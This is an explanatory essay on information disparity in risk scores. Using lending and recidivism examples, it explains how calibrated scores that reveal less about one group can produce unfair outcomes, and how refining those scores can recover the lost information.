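# Information disparity in predicted risk scores: how unequal confidence across groups produces unfair outcomes

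## What a risk score is, and how much it can tell apart

A risk score is the predicted probability that a person will have a given outcome, such as repaying a loan or developing a cancer. Banks, hospitals, employers and colleges use these scores to decide whom to accept, test or hire. A score can be accurate on average for a group without distinguishing between its members. Suppose half the borrowers in a group will repay, and the lender gives every one of them a score of 0.5. The scores match the group's repayment rate, but they don't help the lender tell who will repay, so the lender has to treat all the borrowers alike. If the lender's scores for another group do separate those who will repay from those who won't, people in the two groups will fare differently, possibly only because the lender knows more about one group than the other.

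### Scores, cutoffs and error rates

In a simple example, a lender gives five of twenty loan applicants a score of 0.8 and the other fifteen a score of 0.4. Four of the five would repay a loan, and so would six of the fifteen. The base rate, which is the share of a group that has the outcome, is therefore ten out of twenty, or 0.5.

The lender then picks a cutoff and selects everyone whose score is above it. With a cutoff of 0.5, it lends only to the five applicants at 0.8. The selection rate, the share of the group selected, is 5 in 20, or 0.25. Ten applicants would repay and four of them get a loan, so the true positive rate (the share selected among people who have the outcome) is 0.4. Ten would default and one of them gets a loan, so the false positive rate (the share selected among people who do not have the outcome) is 0.1. Decision makers usually set the cutoff by weighing losses against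 gains. If a default loses the lender as much as a repaid loan earns, lending is profitable when the chance of repayment is above 0.5. If a default loses three times as much, the chance has to be above 0.75.

The outcome here is a good one, and selection is a reward for being likely to have it. In medicine, the outcome is often a disease, and selection means a screening test or a treatment. A low true positive rate means missed cancers in medicine and creditworthy people without loans in lending. A false positive is a healthy person who has a needless test, or a borrower left with debt they cannot repay.

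Each person also has a true risk, written p*, which is the probability of the outcome given everything that could be known about them. "Risk" is the usual term even when, as here, the outcome is repaying a loan. Suppose that ten of the twenty applicants have a true risk of 0.8 and the other ten have a true risk of 0.2. The lender has correctly scored five of the first ten at 0.8. The fifteen applicants scored at 0.4 include five whose true risk is 0.8 and ten whose true risk is 0.2, which averages to 0.4.

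A score is calibrated in a group if, for every score v, a fraction v of the group's members who receive it have the outcome. The lender's score is calibrated, since four of five is 0.8 and six of fifteen is 0.4. Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019), in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, use an equivalent definition in their proofs: the true risks of people with score v average to v. Many writers on fairness ask for calibration within each group separately. As *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains, when a score is perfectly calibrated in every group, a person's group adds nothing to the prediction once the score is known.

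### Why calibration is a weak demand

If the lender instead gave all twenty applicants a score of 0.5, the scores would still be calibrated, because ten of the twenty would repay. The lender would select nobody with a cutoff of 0.5 or higher and everybody with a lower one, so the true and false positive rates would always be equal, either both 0 or both 1.

*On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) calls a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning "well-calibrated but clearly useless". A forecaster who only announces probabilities of 0 or 1 and is always right is also calibrated. All other calibrated forecasters fall between these two in how well they tell rainy days from dry ones.

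*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example in which it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. One forecaster predicts rain with 100% probability on odd days and 0% on even days, while another predicts 50% every day. Both pass a calibration test, so the test cannot tell them apart. The paper also cites a 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra showing that a forecaster can guarantee calibration whatever the weather does. This requires no knowledge of the weather, so passing the test is hardly evidence that a forecaster has such knowledge.

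Conversely, a forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days is badly calibrated but sorts the days perfectly. Past records are enough to correct these forecasts by replacing 75% with 100% and 25% with 0%. The same kind of correction can't help the forecaster who always says 50%, because every day has the same forecast.

Calibration lets you predict how many events will occur, but not which ones, according to Höltgen (2026) in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*. That is enough for a lender that only wants to forecast its total losses, but decisions about single cases require more. In Höltgen's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day counts as a loss of 1 and getting caught in the rain without one counts as a loss of 3, so it is better to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 0.25. Where it rains on three days in ten, a constant forecast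 of 0.3 is calibrated, but anyone who follows it carries an umbrella every day.

Medical statisticians use "discrimination" to mean giving higher scores to patients who have the event than to patients who don't. *Calibration*, a 2019 overview, treats this as a separate aspect of performance from calibration. The term can be confusing in discussions of fairness between groups, where "discrimination" usually means unfair treatment.

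### Information content and information loss

Garg and colleagues measure how much a calibrated score tells apart by asking how uncertain the outcome remains once the score is known. For a person with score z, the variance of the outcome is z(1 − z). This is largest at z = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and it falls to zero at 0 and at 1. The information content of the score in a group is

I(z) = 1 − 4 × the average of z(1 − z),

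where the 4 is there only to make the result run from 0 to 1. (Shannon entropy, the other common measure of uncertainty, would do nearly as well, and Garg and colleagues chose variance because the algebra is simpler.) A score of 0.5 for everyone has information content 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0. A score that is always 0 or 1, and always right, has information content 1.

The definition only makes sense for calibrated scores. A lender could get a perfect I(z) by giving every applicant a score of 1, without knowing anything about them.

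One can also ask how far the score is from the true risk. The information loss is

L = 4 × the average of (p* − z)².

The two quantities look different, but for a calibrated score the loss is exactly the information content of the true risk minus that of the score. To see why, multiply out the square:

L = 4 × (average of p*² − 2 × average of p*z + average of z²).

Take the people who share some score v. Calibration means that their true risks average to v, so the product p*z averages to v² among them, which is what z² is for each of them. Over the whole group, then, the average of p*z equals the average of z², and the expression shrinks to

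L = 4 × (average of p*² − average of z²).

Since p* and z both average to the base rate, this equals I(p*) − I(z). The loss cannot be negative, so no calibrated score has more information content than the true risk.

For the twenty applicants the numbers come out as follows.

| Score | Average of z(1 − z) | Information content | Information loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 0.25 | 0 | 0.36 |
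| 0.8 for five, 0.4 for fifteen | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| True risk: 0.8 for ten, 0.2 for ten | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0 |

A "perfect" score can mean one with no loss or one with an information content of 1. A score equal to the true risk has no loss, but among these applicants its information content is only 0.36, because who repays still depends a good deal on chance. An information content of 1 is possible only if everyone's true risk is 0 or 1. A constant score of 0.5 has the largest possible loss, 1, in a group where half the people have a true risk of 0 and half have a true risk of 1, but it has no loss in a group where everyone's true risk is 0.5.

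### Squared error and the base rate

Information content is closely related to a much older measure, now called the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed for grading probability forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. Among people with a calibrated score v, a share v have a squared difference of (1 − v)² and a share 1 − v have one of v², which average to v(1 − v). So for calibrated scores, the information content is 1 − 4 × the Brier score. Foster and Hart's alternating forecaster has a Brier score of 0 and therefore an information content of 1, while the constant forecaster has a Brier score of 0.25 and an information content of 0.

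Because information content is linked to the Brier score, it can be high even when a risk score doesn't tell people apart. If one person in ten has the outcome and everyone gets a score of 0.1, the Brier score is 0.09, as Hoessly (2025) calculates in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. The information content is then 0.64, but only because guessing "no" for everyone would already be right nine times in ten.

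A standard decomposition shows what is going on. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives it in a few lines: the Brier score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus the spread of the outcome rates across the different scores, plus b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. For a calibrated score the penalty is zero and the spread is simply the variance of z. Putting this into the formula for information content gives

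I(z) = (1 − 2b)² + 4 × the variance of z.

The first term depends only on the base rate. For a cancer that one person in a hundred develops, it is 0.96, even if the score is the same for everyone. So when two groups have different base rates, a higher I(z) in one group may not mean that the score separates people better there, and it is safer to compare the variance term. The information loss doesn't have this problem because the base rate cancels, leaving L = 4 × (the variance of p* − the variance of z).

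Even when base rates are equal, I(z) can be high because the score is close to 0 or 1 for people who were already far from the cutoff, since I(z) averages over the whole group. Garg and colleagues therefore compare scores through refinements. A refinement is a calibrated score that gives different new scores to people who shared an old one, while keeping their average the same.

### Why nobody can measure the loss

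We can compute I(z) from a list of calibrated scores by averaging, and we need outcome records only to check the calibration. The loss also depends on p*, which is harder to determine because each person either repays or doesn't, once. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that we can learn from data how often the outcome happens in a large enough class of people, but not an individual's probability.

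One way to define a person's risk is as the frequency of the outcome among similar people. *On Individual Risk* (2014) gives the example of the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next twelve months. There is plenty of mortality data, but the answer changes with the background variables used to match Sam to other people, and matching on everything leaves him alone in his class. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

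We cannot even find out whether true risks are extreme or middling. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a population in which half the people have a true risk of 1 and half a true risk of 0, but no feasible computation can tell which are which. To an observer with limited computing power, the outcomes look just as they would if everyone had a true risk of 0.5, and the best available score is 0.5 for everyone. The loss from that score is 1 if the true risks are split between 0 and 1, and 0 if they are all 0.5. Höltgen would go further and deny that a model-free p* exists, since on his view every probability is the output of some method of prediction. That would not affect I(z), which needs only the scores, but it would make the loss relative to whatever one takes as the best possible prediction.

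A low I(z) can come from chance or from ignorance, and better data can help only with the ignorance. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) states that individual outcomes can be predicted with high accuracy only if chance plays little part, so that true risks lie near 0 or 1, and the predictor can estimate those risks accurately. In the terms used here, I(p*) must be high and the loss low.

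The difficulty carries over to comparisons. Call the better-predicted group A and the worse-predicted group B. An information disparity is a difference between groups in how much their scores reveal about individuals, and it may show up as a higher I(z) in A. How much more information has the lender lost about B? Subtracting one group's loss from the other's gives

L in B − L in A = (I(z) in A − I(z) in B) + (I(p*) in B − I(p*) in A).

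Only the first bracket can be measured. Garg and colleagues eliminate the second by assuming that true risks are similarly distributed in the two groups, in which case the gap in information content is the gap in loss. It would be enough to assume that I(p*) is equal in both groups, but it is hard to think of a reason to believe this that wouldn't also support the stronger assumption.

Even when two populations have the same base rate, a better Brier score in one doesn't necessarily mean its predictions are closer to the true risks. Hoessly simulated two populations in which half the people have the outcome on average. The true risks were spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the first population and bunched towards the middle in the second. Predictions equal to the true risks had a median Brier score of 0.167 in the first and 0.200 in the second, where lower is better. When Hoessly added random errors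 of up to 0.2 to the predictions for the first population, their score worsened only to 0.179, which was still better than the score of the error-free predictions for the second.

So the assumption has to come from beliefs about the groups rather than from the data. The rival hypothesis is that members of one group are inherently less predictable. Garg and colleagues call it controversial and point out that data cannot in general confirm it. However, a calibrated score for group B with more information content would refute the related claim that B's current score is as informative as a score could be.

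## Two groups of borrowers with the same true risk

When two groups have the same distribution of true risk and face the same cutoff, any difference in how they fare must come from the scores. For example, a lender has 200 loan applicants, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. In each group, 50 applicants will certainly repay (a true risk of 1) and the other 50 will certainly default (a true risk of 0). The lender can tell which applicants in group A will repay, but in group B it knows only that half will.

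### All the good borrowers in one group and none in the other

The lender therefore gives each member of A a correct score of 1 or 0 and everyone in B a score of 0.5. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but the information content is 1 in A and 0 in B. Garg and colleagues use these scores, with a cutoff of 0.7, to show that calibration and a common cutoff don't guarantee fair treatment. The lender makes 50 loans in A, all to people who repay, and none in B, where 50 people would also have repaid. The true positive rate is 1 in A and 0 in B. The false positive rate is 0 in both groups, so an auditor who checked only that rate would find no disparity.

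The lender's decision makes sense given what it knows. A cutoff of 0.7 suits a lender that earns $3 on each repaid loan and loses $7 on each default. A loan to someone with a score of 0.5 would then earn 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $7 = −$2 on average. But the lender also misses out on earnings because it can't tell which borrowers in B are good. Lending to those 50 would have earned it $150, as much as it earns in A.

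Lowering the cutoff for B doesn't solve the problem, since any cutoff below 0.5 also lets in the 50 members of B who will default.

### How the cutoff decides who loses

In a milder example, a quarter of each group has a true risk of 0.2, a quarter 0.4, a quarter 0.6 and a quarter 0.8. The lender gives each person in A a score equal to their true risk. In B it can only tell the upper half from the lower half, so it gives a score of 0.7 to the 50 people whose true risk is 0.6 or 0.8, and 0.3 to everyone else. The average of z(1 − z) is 0.20 in A and 0.21 in B, so the information content is 0.20 in A and 0.16 in B. This small difference can matter a great deal, depending on the cutoff.

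| Cutoff | Selection rate, A | Selection rate, B | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 25% | 0% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 25% | 50% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.55 | 50% | 50% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.35 | 75% | 50% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 100% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

With a cutoff of 0.65, only the 25 people in A with a score of 0.8 get loans, and 20 of them repay. In B, all 50 people with a score of 0.7 get loans, and 35 of them repay. Since 50 people in each group would repay, the true positive rate is 20/50 in A and 35/50 in B.

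The pattern in the table comes from averaging. When the lender gives a single score of 0.7 to people whose true risks are 0.6 and 0.8, it overrates the first and underrates the second. With a cutoff of 0.75, the 25 members of B with a true risk of 0.8 are denied loans that members of A with the same true risk receive. With a cutoff of 0.65, the members of B with a true risk of 0.6 get loans, while applicants in A with the same true risk do not. With a cutoff of 0.55, the lender would accept both kinds of people, so it doesn't matter that it can't tell them apart.

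Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe how pooling people and giving them their average score can raise or lower the number selected, depending on which side of the cutoff the average lies. A strict cutoff therefore tends to exclude the group that the lender knows less about, and a lenient one tends to approve too many of its members. Approval isn't always a benefit, however. At the cutoff of 0.65, 15 people in B default, compared with 5 in A.

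A low false positive rate can therefore be a sign of bad information. Corbett-Davies and Goel demonstrated this with data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The outcome was arrest for a violent offence, and selection meant detention before trial. They supposed that a court detains everyone whose risk is above 25%. Black defendants had a higher false positive rate than white defendants, although the scores were about equally good in both groups at separating defendants who were later rearrested from those who weren't. A randomly chosen defendant who was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant of the same race who wasn't 76% of the time for Black defendants and 75% of the time for white defendants.

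The researchers then deliberately worsened the scores for Black defendants by pooling more and more low-risk people with high-risk people. About 21% of Black defendants were rearrested for violent offences, so the pooled scores clustered below the cutoff and the false positive rate fell. It matched the white rate only when the 76% had dropped to 57%, barely better than a coin toss. A court using those scores would wrongly detain fewer people, but those it detained would no longer be the most dangerous.

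### When there are only so many loans

Sometimes a decision maker has a fixed number of places and fills them in order from the highest score down. Suppose that in the milder example the lender has enough money for only 25 loans among its 200 applicants. The 25 highest scorers are all members of A, each with a score of 0.8, so they get all the loans, and the 25 members of B with the same true risk get none.

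The lender loses nothing by this. It expects 20 of the 25 borrowers to repay, and it could not do better even if it knew everyone's true risk, because nobody's chance of repaying is above 0.8. So it has no financial reason to find out more about B. In the extreme example, by contrast, finding out more would have gained it another 50 good customers.

With 50 loans to make, the lender accepts the same 25 members of A, who are that group's best applicants. It then chooses 25 at random from the upper half of B, the 50 members who share a score of 0.7. The selection rate is now 25% in both groups, but on average 17.5 of the B borrowers repay, compared with 20 in A. A person with a true risk of 0.8 is certain of a loan in A but has an even chance in B.

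### What happens if selection rates have to be equal

One could require the lender to accept the same share of each group, a rule often called demographic parity. In the extreme example, with a cutoff of 0.7, the lender already makes 50 loans in A, so it would have to make 50 in B. Everyone in B has the same score, so it might as well pick borrowers at random. Half of the people it picks will repay and half will default. The selection rates are then equal, but the true positive rate is only 0.5 in B, compared with 1 in A, and the false positive rate in B has risen from 0 to 0.5.

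The lender earns $150 on its loans in A and loses $100 on those in B, so it still makes a profit. If B made up more than 60% of the applicants, the losses would be larger than the earnings, and the lender would do better to satisfy the rule by lending to nobody.

Requiring equal true positive rates would be even worse. The lender has to accept two people in B on average to reach one good borrower, and it loses $4 on them. It earns only $3 from the matching good borrower in A. If the groups are the same size, its best choice is to make no loans, which takes loans away from A without giving any to B.

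Loans can also harm borrowers who can't repay them. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled this by letting a lending decision change a borrower's credit score. In their simulations, a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting, so the chance of repayment must exceed two thirds for a loan to raise the borrower's score on average. A borrower with a 0.5 chance of repaying loses 37.5 points on average.

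In the extreme example, these figures mean that without any rule, the 50 loans in A raise that group's average credit score by 37.5 points, while B's average doesn't change. If the lender also has to make 50 random loans in B, B's average falls by 18.75 points. The rule meant to help B therefore widens the gap between the groups from 37.5 to 56.25 points, on top of any gap they started with.

Liu and colleagues tried the same rule on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned it, equal selection rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times as much, equal selection rates did not lower it, because the bank made fewer loans to white applicants and so needed fewer loans to Black applicants to match the rate. Neither lending for profit alone nor equal true positive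 rates lowered the average in either case.

The result depends on the assumed values of 75 and 150 points. The model also assumes that being refused a loan doesn't lower a person's score, so the 50 good borrowers in B who are refused when the lender follows its own interest appear as a loss only in the growing gap between the groups. Someone who needs a loan to start a business or buy a house may think this leaves out the most important harm.

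Garg and colleagues' argument requires only that the predicted scores differ, even if the two groups are equally creditworthy. The extreme example shows this, since the true risks there are the same. The 2003 data can't show it as clearly, because the two groups had different credit scores to begin with and the danger could seem to come from real differences in creditworthiness.

The danger depends on the kind of mistake the lender makes. Liu and colleagues found that equal selection rates are less likely to do harm when the bank underestimates a whole group, because the extra loans then go to people who already deserved them. The lender in the extreme example doesn't underestimate B, since its average score for the group is exactly right, but it has no way to choose among B's members. Garg and colleagues would rather fix the scores themselves.

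### Leaving information out on purpose

A lender could also create such a disparity deliberately. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to turn down Black applicants without appearing to. Black applicants mostly live in zip codes with high default rates, but within each zip code Black and white applicants default equally often. The bank scores people by zip code alone, ignoring income and credit history. Its scores are calibrated for both races, and it can use them to justify refusing nearly every Black applicant, including many who would have qualified on their own records. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighbourhood.

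This works because the average Black applicant in the example falls short of the cutoff. When selection is a punishment, a decision maker can discriminate by ignoring information about the group it favours. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) gives an example in which 20% of Black defendants would reoffend, and a court uses details such as prior arrests to sort them into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. Suppose white defendants also reoffend at a rate of 20%, and the court gives them all that score. If it detains everyone above 30%, it will jail the Black defendants with a 40% risk and release every white defendant, even though the scores are calibrated and the cutoff is the same for everyone.

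Nobody can detect this from the scores and outcomes alone. The lender in the extreme example might have no records on B, or it might have thrown them away, and its scores would look the same either way. An auditor would have to find out what other information the lender had or could easily have collected.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* reports no evidence that organisations have deliberately ignored useful information when building risk scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that inexperienced designers can do the same harm by accidentally overlooking a good predictor. Lenders may also have thinner credit records for some groups, as in the US mortgage market. It therefore seems more useful to ask what information a lender left out than what it intended.

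### Why the impossibility theorems do not cover this case

The groups in these examples have the same true risk, whereas the well-known result that some fairness conditions can't all hold at once is about groups with different base rates. That result became prominent through COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. Defenders of COMPAS answered that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both races.

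Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how both sides could be right. Write PPV for the share of selected people who have the outcome (the "positive predictive value"). With b as the base rate again,

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate.

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so b/(1 − b), the ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders, is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If PPV and the true positive rate were the same for both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

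When base rates are equal, the first factor is the same for both groups, so the formula still allows their error rates to differ but no longer requires it. In the milder example with a cutoff of 0.65, b/(1 − b) is 1 in both groups. PPV is 0.8 in A and 0.7 in B, and the formula correctly gives false positive rates of 0.1 and 0.3. Chouldechova notes that calibrated scores can have different PPVs when the groups' scores are spread differently, as they are here.

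*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar theorem about scores, without any cutoff. A score can be both calibrated in each group and balanced between the groups only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Balance means that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't have it.

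The proof is short. Let y be the average score of people who have the outcome and x the average score of those who don't. In a calibrated group, the average score of everyone together is the base rate, so

(1 − b)x + by = b.

On a graph of x and y, this is a straight line. Two groups with different base rates have different lines, which cross only at the point x = 0, y = 1, where prediction is perfect. If balance holds, both groups must be at that point.

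If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide, and the groups can be anywhere on that line. In our examples, b is 0.5 and the line is x + y = 1. In the extreme example, A is at x = 0 and y = 1, while B is at x = 0.5 and y = 0.5. In the milder one, A is at x = 0.4 and y = 0.6, while B is at x = 0.42 and y = 0.58.

A group's place on the line depends on its information content. Among people with a score of z, a share z have the outcome, so y is the average of z² divided by b. When b is 0.5, y is twice the average of z², and x is 1 − y. The difference y − x is then 4 × the average of z² − 1, which is the information content. The two groups' values are 1 and 0 in the extreme example and 0.20 and 0.16 in the milder one. For other base rates the formula is more complicated, but two calibrated groups with equal base rates are still balanced only if their scores have the same information content.

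Equal base rates make balance possible but don't guarantee it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a lender could always achieve balance in this case by giving everybody the same score, but it would have to ignore what it knew about A. The conflict they found with unequal base rates would remain however much the lender learned, unless it could predict perfectly. The disparity between A and B, however, would disappear if the lender knew as much about B as it does about A.

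*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves a newer impossibility result that does apply when base rates are equal. If two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of fairness tests and still fail another one. Each test compares the groups in one respect, and a finite list always leaves some respects unchecked. Similarly, on a small scale, the groups in the milder example look identical at a cutoff of 0.55 but very different at 0.65.

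However, under the theorem, any difference between the groups' data is a possible source of unfairness. Two groups of applicants who differed only in average age would fail some fairness test, whether or not anyone was worse off. The theorem is a good reason to distrust checklists, but it doesn't help us decide which failures matter.

### Score gaps that cancel out

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* measures how far a score falls short of the conditions that Kleinberg and colleagues laid down. It assumes that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily in each group. For lending, the identity is

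weighted score gap among repayers + weighted score gap among defaulters + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × (A's share of repayers − A's share of defaulters).

A score gap is group A's average score minus group B's among people with the same outcome. Each gap gets more weight when the outcome is common and when both groups are well represented among the people who have it. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' repayment rates at the same score. The paper calls the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

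When the base rates are equal, A makes up the same share of repayers as of defaulters, and the budget is zero however inaccurate the scores are. In the extreme example, A's repayers average a score of 1 and B's average 0.5, a gap of +0.5. A's defaulters average 0 and B's average 0.5, a gap of −0.5. Both gaps have a weight of 0.125 and there is no miscalibration, so the total is 0.0625 − 0.0625 = 0. Yet at a cutoff of 0.7, none of B's repayers gets a loan.

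The gaps cancel because one favours A's repayers and the other favours B's defaulters. But a good borrower in B doesn't benefit from a high score given to somebody else. The paper says that it doesn't regard such offsets as ethically acceptable, and that a regulator could look at the sizes of the gaps without their signs. This would reveal the problem in our examples. Added up without signs or weights, the gaps come to 1 in the extreme example and 0.04 in the milder one, which are the differences in information content between A and B.

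The paper also describes accuracy and fairness as complements, because the identity implies that a more accurate score has a smaller budget to distribute. A smaller budget helps when base rates differ, but with equal base rates the budget is already zero, and greater accuracy can make the score less fair. Suppose the lender at first knows nothing about anyone and gives all 200 applicants a score of 0.5. It then learns which members of A will repay. The mean squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.125, while the two score gaps grow from 0 to 0.5 each. If the lender had 50 loans to give out, about 25 would have gone to members of B before it learned this, and none would now.

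## A proposal to recover lost information by refining scores

When a lender learns more only about group A, group B can end up with fewer loans. Garg and colleagues propose learning more about B and combining it with the existing score, without losing any information the lender already had. They prove that the best decisions available under a fairness rule are then at least as good as before. The proof requires a stricter definition of "more information" than an increase in information content.

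### Why more information is not always better

Suppose a lender can choose between two calibrated scores for 100 applicants, 50 of whom will repay. The scores are the 3/4 score and the 2/3 score, named for their highest values. The 3/4 score assigns 1/3 to 60 people and 3/4 to the other 40. Its information content is 1 − 4 × (0.6 × 2/9 + 0.4 × 3/16), or 0.17. The 2/3 score assigns 0 to 25 people and 2/3 to the other 75, and its information content is 0.33.

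Garg and colleagues use this pair to show that the score with less information can be better. At a cutoff of 0.7, a lender with the 3/4 score makes 40 loans, and 30 of the borrowers repay, while a lender with the 2/3 score can't lend to anyone. The table gives the profit at three cutoffs, with gains and losses chosen so that the lender breaks even on a borrower whose score equals the cutoff.

| Cutoff | Gain from a repaid loan | Loss from a default | Profit with the 3/4 score | Profit with the 2/3 score |
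|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5 | $5 | $100 | $125 |
| 0.6 | $4 | $6 | $60 | $50 |
| 0.7 | $3 | $7 | $20 | $0 |

The profits are equal at a cutoff of 4/7, or about 0.57. The 2/3 score does better below that cutoff, and the 3/4 score does better between 4/7 and 3/4. The 2/3 score's high information content comes from the 25 people who are certain to default, but a lender with a strict cutoff would have turned them down anyway. Such a lender needs to know which of the others are safe, and only the 3/4 score helps with that.

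### What counts as a refinement

The statistician David Blackwell worked on a general version of this problem in the early 1950s. He treated one experiment as at least as good as another if adding random noise to its results could reproduce the other's behaviour. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, found that several ways of comparing experiments agree when there are only two possibilities, such as repaying and defaulting. The comparison then depends on the rates of the two kinds of error.

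DeGroot and Fienberg applied this idea to calibrated forecasters and called it refinement. Forecaster X is at least as refined as forecaster Y if someone could imitate Y's forecasts using only X's forecasts and a randomising device. DeGroot (1987) explains in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* that you would then choose X's forecast over Y's for any decision. This standard is so strong that many pairs of forecasters can't be ranked.

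The 3/4 score and the 2/3 score are such a pair. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, give a test that compares the areas under the two scores' cumulative distributions. When the scores have the same average, this is equivalent to comparing the lender's profits at every possible cutoff, and here each score gives higher profits at some cutoffs. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, measure the largest advantage that one score has over another in any decision. They scale the decisions so that the outcome changes the payoff of an action by at most 1. On that scale, the 2/3 score has an advantage of up to 0.17 in some decisions, and the 3/4 score has an advantage of up to 0.07 in others.

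The refinements that Garg and colleagues use track individuals, because the new score z′ must average v among the same people whose old score z was v. In the milder borrower example, B's score of 0.7 can be refined by giving 0.6 to half of the people who have it and 0.8 to the other half, provided the new scores are calibrated.

Following individuals matters because two forecasters can be equally refined and still know different things. DeGroot describes two calibrated experts who always predict either 1/4 or 3/4, yet anyone who hears both predictions knows for certain whether the event will happen. For example, suppose that out of sixteen days both experts say 3/4 on nine, both say 1/4 on one, and they disagree on the other six, with each expert giving the higher prediction on three of those. If it rains on exactly the ten days when they agree, each expert is calibrated, and comparing their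 predictions shows whether it will rain.

The algebra for information loss also applies to refinements, with z′ replacing the true risk. Refining z to z′ therefore raises the information content by 4 × the average of (z′ − z)², which can't be negative. The true risk refines every calibrated score, and Garg and colleagues suggest treating any refinement as a candidate for the true risk.

### The same number of loans, but to better borrowers

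Suppose a lender selects a fixed share of a group, starting with the highest scores, and then switches to a refinement of its old score. Garg and colleagues prove in a lemma that the switch can't lower the true positive rate or the PPV (the share of selected people who have the outcome), and can't raise the false positive rate.

To see why, suppose that the refined score is each person's true probability of repaying. With a fixed number of loans, lending to the people with the highest refined scores then gives the most expected repayers, so selecting by the old score can't give more. The same holds without this assumption, because both scores are calibrated and the refined score averages to the old one among people who shared it. Each selection therefore has the same expected number of repayers as it would if the assumption were true. With the number of loans fixed, all three rates depend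 only on how many of the borrowers repay, so they improve together.

In the milder example, the 100 members of B have old scores of 0.3 and 0.7. A refined score that matches everyone's true risk gives the following results.

| Loans in B | Repaid, old score | Repaid, refined score | True positive rate, old | True positive rate, refined | False positive rate, old | False positive rate, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
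| 25 | 17.5 | 20 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 35 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 75 | 42.5 | 45 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With 50 loans there is no improvement, because the lender already knew which half of B was the better one.

### Profit, disparity and impact

The main theorem concerns a lender that also has to satisfy a fairness rule. It can set a different cutoff for each group and use a lottery among people exactly at the cutoff. Garg and colleagues consider three quantities:

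- the lender's profit;
- the disparity between the groups, measured by selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates;
- the impact on B, meaning the average benefit or harm that loans do to its members.

The lender optimises one of these while keeping the other two within stated limits. If it switches to scores that refine the old ones in both groups, the best result it can achieve is at least as good as before.

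The proof takes the lender's best rule under the old scores and builds a matching rule under the refined ones. Write s for the share of a group that the lender selects, b for the group's base rate and t for the chance of repayment at which the lender breaks even. In suitable units, the profit per member of the group is

s × (PPV − t) = b × true positive rate − s × t = s × (1 − t) − (1 − b) × false positive rate.

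These are three ways of writing the same amount, one for each measure of disparity. If the rule is about selection rates, the lender keeps s unchanged in each group. By the lemma, the PPV is no lower, so the profit is no lower. If the rule is about true positive rates, the refined scores let the lender keep those rates without selecting more people, so the term s × t is no larger and the profit is no lower. If the rule is about false positive rates, the lender can keep those rates without selecting fewer people, and again the profit is no lower.

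The impact on B has the same form, with a different break-even point, so it doesn't get worse either. The new rule therefore has the same disparity as the old one, and at least as much profit and impact. The lender can use this rule or look for a better one.

A requirement of equal selection rates can look expensive merely because the scores are poor. In the milder example, suppose a default costs the lender $3 and a repaid loan earns it $1, which makes the cutoff 0.75. The lender expects to earn $5 from the 25 members of A with a score of 0.8. If it must also make 25 loans in B, it has to choose at random among people with a score of 0.7, and it expects to lose $5 on them, which wipes out its profit. With the refined scores, it can find 25 people in B whose true chance of repaying is 0.8, so it satisfies the rule and expects to earn $5 in each group.

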